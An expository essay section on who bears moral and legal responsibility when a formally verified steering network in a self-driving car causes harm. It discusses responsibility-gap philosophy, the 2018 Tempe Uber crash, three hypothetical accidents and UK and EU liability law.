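In aviation, a regulator normally reviews the evidence and approves the design before passengers fly. Under Regulation No. 185, national approval authorities will similarly review a carmaker's safety case before its vehicles go on sale and receive reports from the road afterwards. In the United States, Sidley notes that manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, mostly acts after vehicles are in use, through investigations and recalls, although some states, including California, require permits for driverless cars. According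 to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA is updating its guidance and may add a chapter on safety cases, but following it will be voluntary. A proof could make outside review easier, because anyone with the network, the property and a verifier can rerun it. But companies rarely publish their weights, so an outsider can rerun the proof only if the company agrees to share them or a regulator has the power to demand them.

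## Who is responsible when a verified component causes harm

Suppose a car with a verified steering network kills someone, and an expert reruns the proof and finds it valid. The victim's family will still want to know who was responsible. Some philosophers think that when a learned component causes harm, there may be a *responsibility gap*, in which it seems that someone should answer for the harm but no one meets the conditions for doing so.

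### Four senses of responsibility

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan et al., 2023) distinguishes four senses of "responsible", following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. People are *causally* responsible for a crash if something they did was one of its causes. *Role* responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a job, such as an assessor's duty to review a safety case. *Legal liability* means the law can punish someone or make them pay. People are *morally* responsible for an outcome if it was their own doing, or if others can fairly blame or praise them for it.

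An insurer may be liable for a crash it did nothing to cause. An assessor who approves a safety case without reading it has failed in her role even if the car turns out to be safe. A steering network can have a task and cause a crash, but Porter and colleagues hold that it can't be blameworthy, because it can't choose to act differently. No legal system treats it as a person that could be liable. The dispute about responsibility gaps is mostly about moral responsibility.

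### Why there might be a gap

The best-known argument comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). In outline:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over it.
2. With ordinary machines, responsibility follows the operating manual. Operators who know from the manual how a machine behaves can control it, so they answer for what it does. If it behaves differently, the manufacturer answers.
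3. No manual can describe in detail how a learning machine will behave, because that depends on weights nobody can read and on what the machine meets in use.
4. So for some of what the machine does, neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control.
5. So it is unfair to hold anyone responsible for the harm that results.

A candle illustrates the second premise. Someone who burns their house down with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is at fault.

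The third premise fits some machines better than others. Matthias imagines a lift that keeps adapting to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. A steering network that stops learning before installation is more predictable because the manufacturer can test the exact version that will be used, although its weights are still unreadable.

Matthias argues that even if engineers prove the lift's behaviour will eventually become optimal, it could still make mistakes before then. He also doesn't think statistics about lifts in general can guarantee against error. These objections don't apply to a robustness proof, because it covers every input in the verified set. Within that set, the proof works rather like the candle's manual and gives manufacturers back some of the foresight that Matthias thinks they have lost. They can foresee that the property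 will hold, but not whether the car will crash.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about war. In his example, an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and they built it to make choices they couldn't predict. The commander didn't control those choices. Punishing the weapon makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

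Sparrow makes an exception, though, for weapons that are merely hard to predict. He compares using one to firing long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. A steering network has no goals of its own, so it is like the artillery, and by Sparrow's reasoning the people who decided to put it on the road would be responsible for any harm it causes.

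Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think the debate has treated four separate problems as one. In a *culpability* gap, nobody is to blame. In a *moral accountability* gap, people can't explain to one another why something happened, and in a *public accountability* gap, citizens can't get an explanation from public bodies. An *active responsibility* gap arises when engineers or managers don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to act on it. None of these gaps requires a machine that learns, since large bureaucracies have long caused harm to which so many people each contributed a little that it is hard to blame any of them.

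A proof could make blame easier to assign because it records what the verification team claimed. But it could also lead an engineer to feel that her duty to prevent harm ended when the verifier returned "proved".

### Why there might not be

Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that moral responsibility is a flexible practice, which people can extend to new technology. In *Technologically Blurred Accountability?* (2017), Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer point out that a responsibility gap exists only if no one is to blame for a harm and it is still fitting to hold someone to account. They argue that everyday ideas about responsibility can deal with the supposed examples of such gaps. Kiener (2025) goes further and describes a "responsibility abundance", in which many people are responsible for the harm an AI system causes.

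Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that responsibility gaps exist but think some are ordinary and harmless. They give the example of a bridge, which engineers build to a *tolerance level*, the degree of reliability the public is owed, given what more reliability would cost. If a 7-ton truck crosses a bridge marked for 5 tons and it collapses, the driver is to blame. If the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are to blame, and probably the inspector is too. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a well-built bridge, no one is to blame, because making it strong enough would have taken money that could do more good elsewhere.

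*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap, for instance when a machine takes over a tragic choice, one that would burden anyone who had to make it. That reason doesn't apply to keeping a car in its lane, which isn't a tragic choice.

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, looks for control at the moment someone switches the machine on. He imagines an automated car factory that finds a part missing and, without instructions, redesigns the car around it. Nobody foresaw the new design, but the factory could not have started by itself, and whoever started it could foresee that an autonomous system might make mistakes. Calderonio thinks this narrows the responsibility gap but does not necessarily close it.

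The argument's weakness is that deciding whether a machine runs gives little control over what it does next. The argument could also place responsibility on the wrong person. If pressing a button to start automated steering were enough to make a driver responsible, she would answer for every mistake in a network she knows nothing about. The manufacturer knew far more about the network, and it also started the system, in effect, when it released the software to customers.

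### The gap between intention and specification

Simon Burton and colleagues, in *Mind the Gaps* (2020), trace the problem to an earlier stage of engineering, where there is a *semantic gap* between what designers intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. The gap is wide for autonomous systems because their surroundings are complicated, their behaviour is hard to predict, and they take over decisions that people used to make by judgement, such as how to "drive carefully", which no one had to define for human drivers.

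On this account, a semantic gap can lead to a responsibility gap. If engineers can't fully state what a system should do, they can't foresee or control everything it will do, and they have an excuse when it causes harm. A liability gap may follow, in which victims can't get compensation because no one is legally at fault.

A robustness proof does not narrow the semantic gap, because it takes the specification as given. It can make the gap easier to see, since a formal property must be stated exactly, but this helps only if someone compares the property with what they wanted.

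### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety driver behind the wheel was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she wasn't watching the road. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) mapped who was supposed to do what and marked where each had failed in *What's my role?*.

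The software in Uber's car repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian ahead. Each time, it discarded the record of her path, so it couldn't predict where she was going and warned the driver too late. The US National Transportation Safety Board also found that Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. This is a clear example of the semantic gap, because the designers surely intended the car to avoid hitting people wherever they crossed.

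A proof that small changes to the image could not change the label would have addressed a real weakness, but probably not enough of it. Herzberg was moving, so successive images differed by far more than the tiny pixel changes that such proofs usually cover.

Ryan and colleagues list seven findings about possible causes of the Uber crash. Four concern Uber, which monitored its drivers too little, analysed risks poorly, switched off the car's built-in automatic braking and had a weak safety culture. The other three concern the driver's inattention, the pedestrian's crossing and the lack of government oversight. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the pedestrian's family, so no court ruled on its liability. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

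She had failed in her role, and Ryan and colleagues don't deny that she was blameworthy. But they argue that other people's failures had made her role harder. A late warning left her less time to react, and Uber had underestimated how easily people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. They use the term "liability sink" for an operator who takes the blame for what a system did.

Madeleine Clare Elish had already described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human closest to an automated system often similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation and the company behind it. In her main examples, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, early accounts stressed the operators' errors more than the machines and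 procedures that had confused them. Case studies can't show how often this happens, but Tempe fits the pattern well.

### Three accidents with one verified network

To see what a proof changes, suppose a car steers itself on highways at 20 mph while its driver watches the road. An engineer specifies that in daytime fog, the average steering angle along a route may shift by no more than 0.84 degrees. Another company supplies the verifier, which reports the property as proved. An outside assessor approves the safety case, and the manufacturer sells the car.

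On a foggy afternoon, a car drifts out of its lane on a bend and hits a van. Every image from its camera was in the verified set, and the network satisfied the verified property. But the specification limited only the average error, and on this bend the error was three times that limit.

Fog persists after sunset, and the car's headlights light it up. The verified set contains only daytime images, and the network steers the car off the road.

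Suppose a manufacturer compresses a verified network's weights to save memory and sends the new version to every car. The proof applied only to the original weights. The compressed network makes larger errors in fog, and a car leaves its lane.

| | The bend | The dusk | The update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification's author | Could foresee that an average may hide a large local error, and chose the average | Could foresee fog after dark and record that the proof excludes it, but couldn't control when people drive | Could foresee that the weights might change and warn that the proof would lapse |
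| Verifier's maker | Had no say in the property | Had no say in the verified set | Couldn't know about the update |
| Assessor | Could question the average and refuse approval | Could ask what the car does outside the verified set | Could demand a new proof after each update, but never saw this one |
| Manufacturer | Could test the network on tight bends and reject the property | Could foresee driving at dusk and make the car hand over or stop in time | Knew about the update and could rerun the verifier |
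| Driver | Could foresee fog, but had too little time to act | Could see that it was getting dark, but not where the verified set ended | Couldn't know that the network had changed |

In the bend accident, the obvious person to question is whoever wrote the specification, along with whoever accepted her choice. Porter and colleagues say that a role should be achievable for the person who holds it. The driver's was not, though she is easy to blame because her job was to watch the road. By the formula from the steering study, an error of k times the limit uses up the lane margin in 1.85/√k seconds. An error of three times the limit leaves about 1.07 seconds, and a surprised driver needs roughly 1.5 seconds to react. She could not react in time to any error above about 1.5 times the limit.

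Responsibility for the dusk accident is less clear. Suppose the manual says that automated steering is only for daytime fog. Sparrow thinks that disclosing a limitation shifts responsibility to whoever uses the system regardless. That seems right for a driver who switches it on at midnight, but harsh for one whose journey runs into the evening. The verified set consists of pixel values, so she can't tell by looking out of the window whether the proof still applies.

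Fog after sunset is common, so the manufacturer cannot fairly compare it with the 300-year flood, even though both lie beyond what the engineers designed for. A tolerance level, in Simpson and Müller's sense, is the reliability that people are owed, whereas the limits of a verified set may depend on which images the team had and what its verifier could handle. The comparison would be fairer if volcanic ash had interfered with the camera on a road where nobody had reason to expect it, and then perhaps nobody would be to blame.

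There is little doubt that the manufacturer is responsible for the update accident, because it changed the network and could have rerun the verifier, probably within minutes for a network this small. If the false assumption had instead been that the verifier was sound, the verifier's maker would have to explain the bug. If the bug was a known kind of mistake, such as ignoring rounding, the maker could have foreseen it, and the manufacturer could have used a second verifier. If careful people had checked the program and missed the bug, and road tests had revealed no problem, the case would come closest to a real gap in responsibility.

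### Does a certificate narrow the gap or widen it?

A proof arguably narrows the gap in responsibility because somebody signs a precise claim. Without one, an engineer can say that the network "performed well in fog" and, after an accident on a bend, plead that no one could have known what it would do there. With a proof, investigators can compare the exact property with what went wrong. In the bend accident, they would quickly find that the property was stated as an average, and who approved it.

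On the opposite view, a proof gives everyone an excuse. The specification's author followed the company's usual method, and the verifier's maker can show that the verifier worked. The assessor checked that a proof existed, and the manufacturer relied on the assessor. Some of these excuses may be valid. Ryan and colleagues note that it can be unreasonable to hold people liable if they diligently followed good practice. But they add that there is little agreement on what good practice is for machine learning, so it is hard to tell whether someone was diligent or only completed the required steps.

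In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) show how a series of decisions can leave nobody responsible. Two factories each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river. Factory A decides to dump its pollutant into the river, and factory B, knowing this, does the same. B couldn't have saved the fish, because A had already dumped enough to kill them. A couldn't have guaranteed their survival either, because B might have dumped anyway. If a party is responsible only when it could have guaranteed a different outcome, neither factory is responsible.

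But if A had held back, B would have been responsible for any dead fish. Jiang and Naumov therefore hold A responsible for the gap itself. They prove that when each party acts once, in order and knowing the earlier decisions, someone is always responsible either for the harm or for a gap of this kind. (This presupposes that some combination of choices would have prevented the harm.)

The specification's author can be in A's position. If she hands over a certificate without its assumptions, the manufacturer may not realise that an update invalidates the proof, but a manufacturer that ignores a list of them has no excuse. Real development teams are less orderly than the factories, and people often don't know what others decided before them. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will be responsible, but it does give a good reason to pass the assumptions on in writing.

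A certificate probably makes it easier to blame someone for a false statement and harder to blame anyone for a missing one. For example, someone signed the statement that the average stays below 0.84 degrees, but nobody signed a statement about dusk, and each party can assume that it was another's job. A company could address this by making a named person responsible for each item in the trusted base and each premise between the component and a safe car. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci endorse a similar condition, which they call *tracing*. It requires at least one person who understands the system's capabilities and limits and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does. The person also needs the power to delay a release, because otherwise the company has only chosen in advance whom to blame.

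### What the law assigns without fault

Lawmakers can assign legal responsibility without settling these questions. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", to take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. The person in the driving seat is then immune from prosecution for how the car drives, though not for matters such as insurance. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold or falsify important safety information, and senior managers can be guilty too. A 2018 Act makes the insurer compensate victims when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault.

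Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to start pilots of driverless passenger services in spring 2026 and bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, private drivers do not yet have the immunity as of December 2026.

The driver in the three accidents wouldn't have this protection anyway. Under the Act, a car drives itself only if nobody has to monitor it in order to intervene immediately, and that was her job. She would still legally be the driver, even on the bend, where she had no time to act. The Act protects people from becoming crumple zones in fully self-driving cars, but not in cars they have to supervise.

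The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that come onto the market after that date. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

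A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A valid proof is no defence if the product is defective, so the victim of the bend accident could have a strong claim. Manufacturers are also liable for defects that their updates introduce. For the dusk accident, a court would consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the car, so a line in the manual might not protect the company. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses, so manufacturers would find it harder to keep a network's weights secret after a crash.

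In many countries a manufacturer can escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A company misled by a hidden bug in its verifier might try this defence. The defence would probably fail if another verifier or a thorough road test could have exposed the network's errors.

Paying compensation does not imply guilt. Simpson and Müller give the example of a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in a small, acceptable share of patients. The company that sells it may owe those who hallucinate compensation even though it was right to sell the drug. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that liability rules can draw attention away from prevention. A rich company can treat damages as a running cost, and careless engineering that hurts nobody goes unpunished.

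The remaining moral question is whether it was acceptable to sell the car at all, when its makers knew it would sometimes meet conditions outside the verified set. Simpson and Müller, writing about weapons, argue that imposing such a risk is acceptable only if the people exposed to it are safer than they were before and the risk is as low as is technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this leaves engineers to decide how much safety is enough. They note that courts in medical cases have moved away from relying entirely on doctors' opinions about what counts as reasonable care. Likewise, if the standard for verified cars is whatever engineers can feasibly prove, the limits of their verifiers will determine how much risk falls on pedestrians who never agreed to it.
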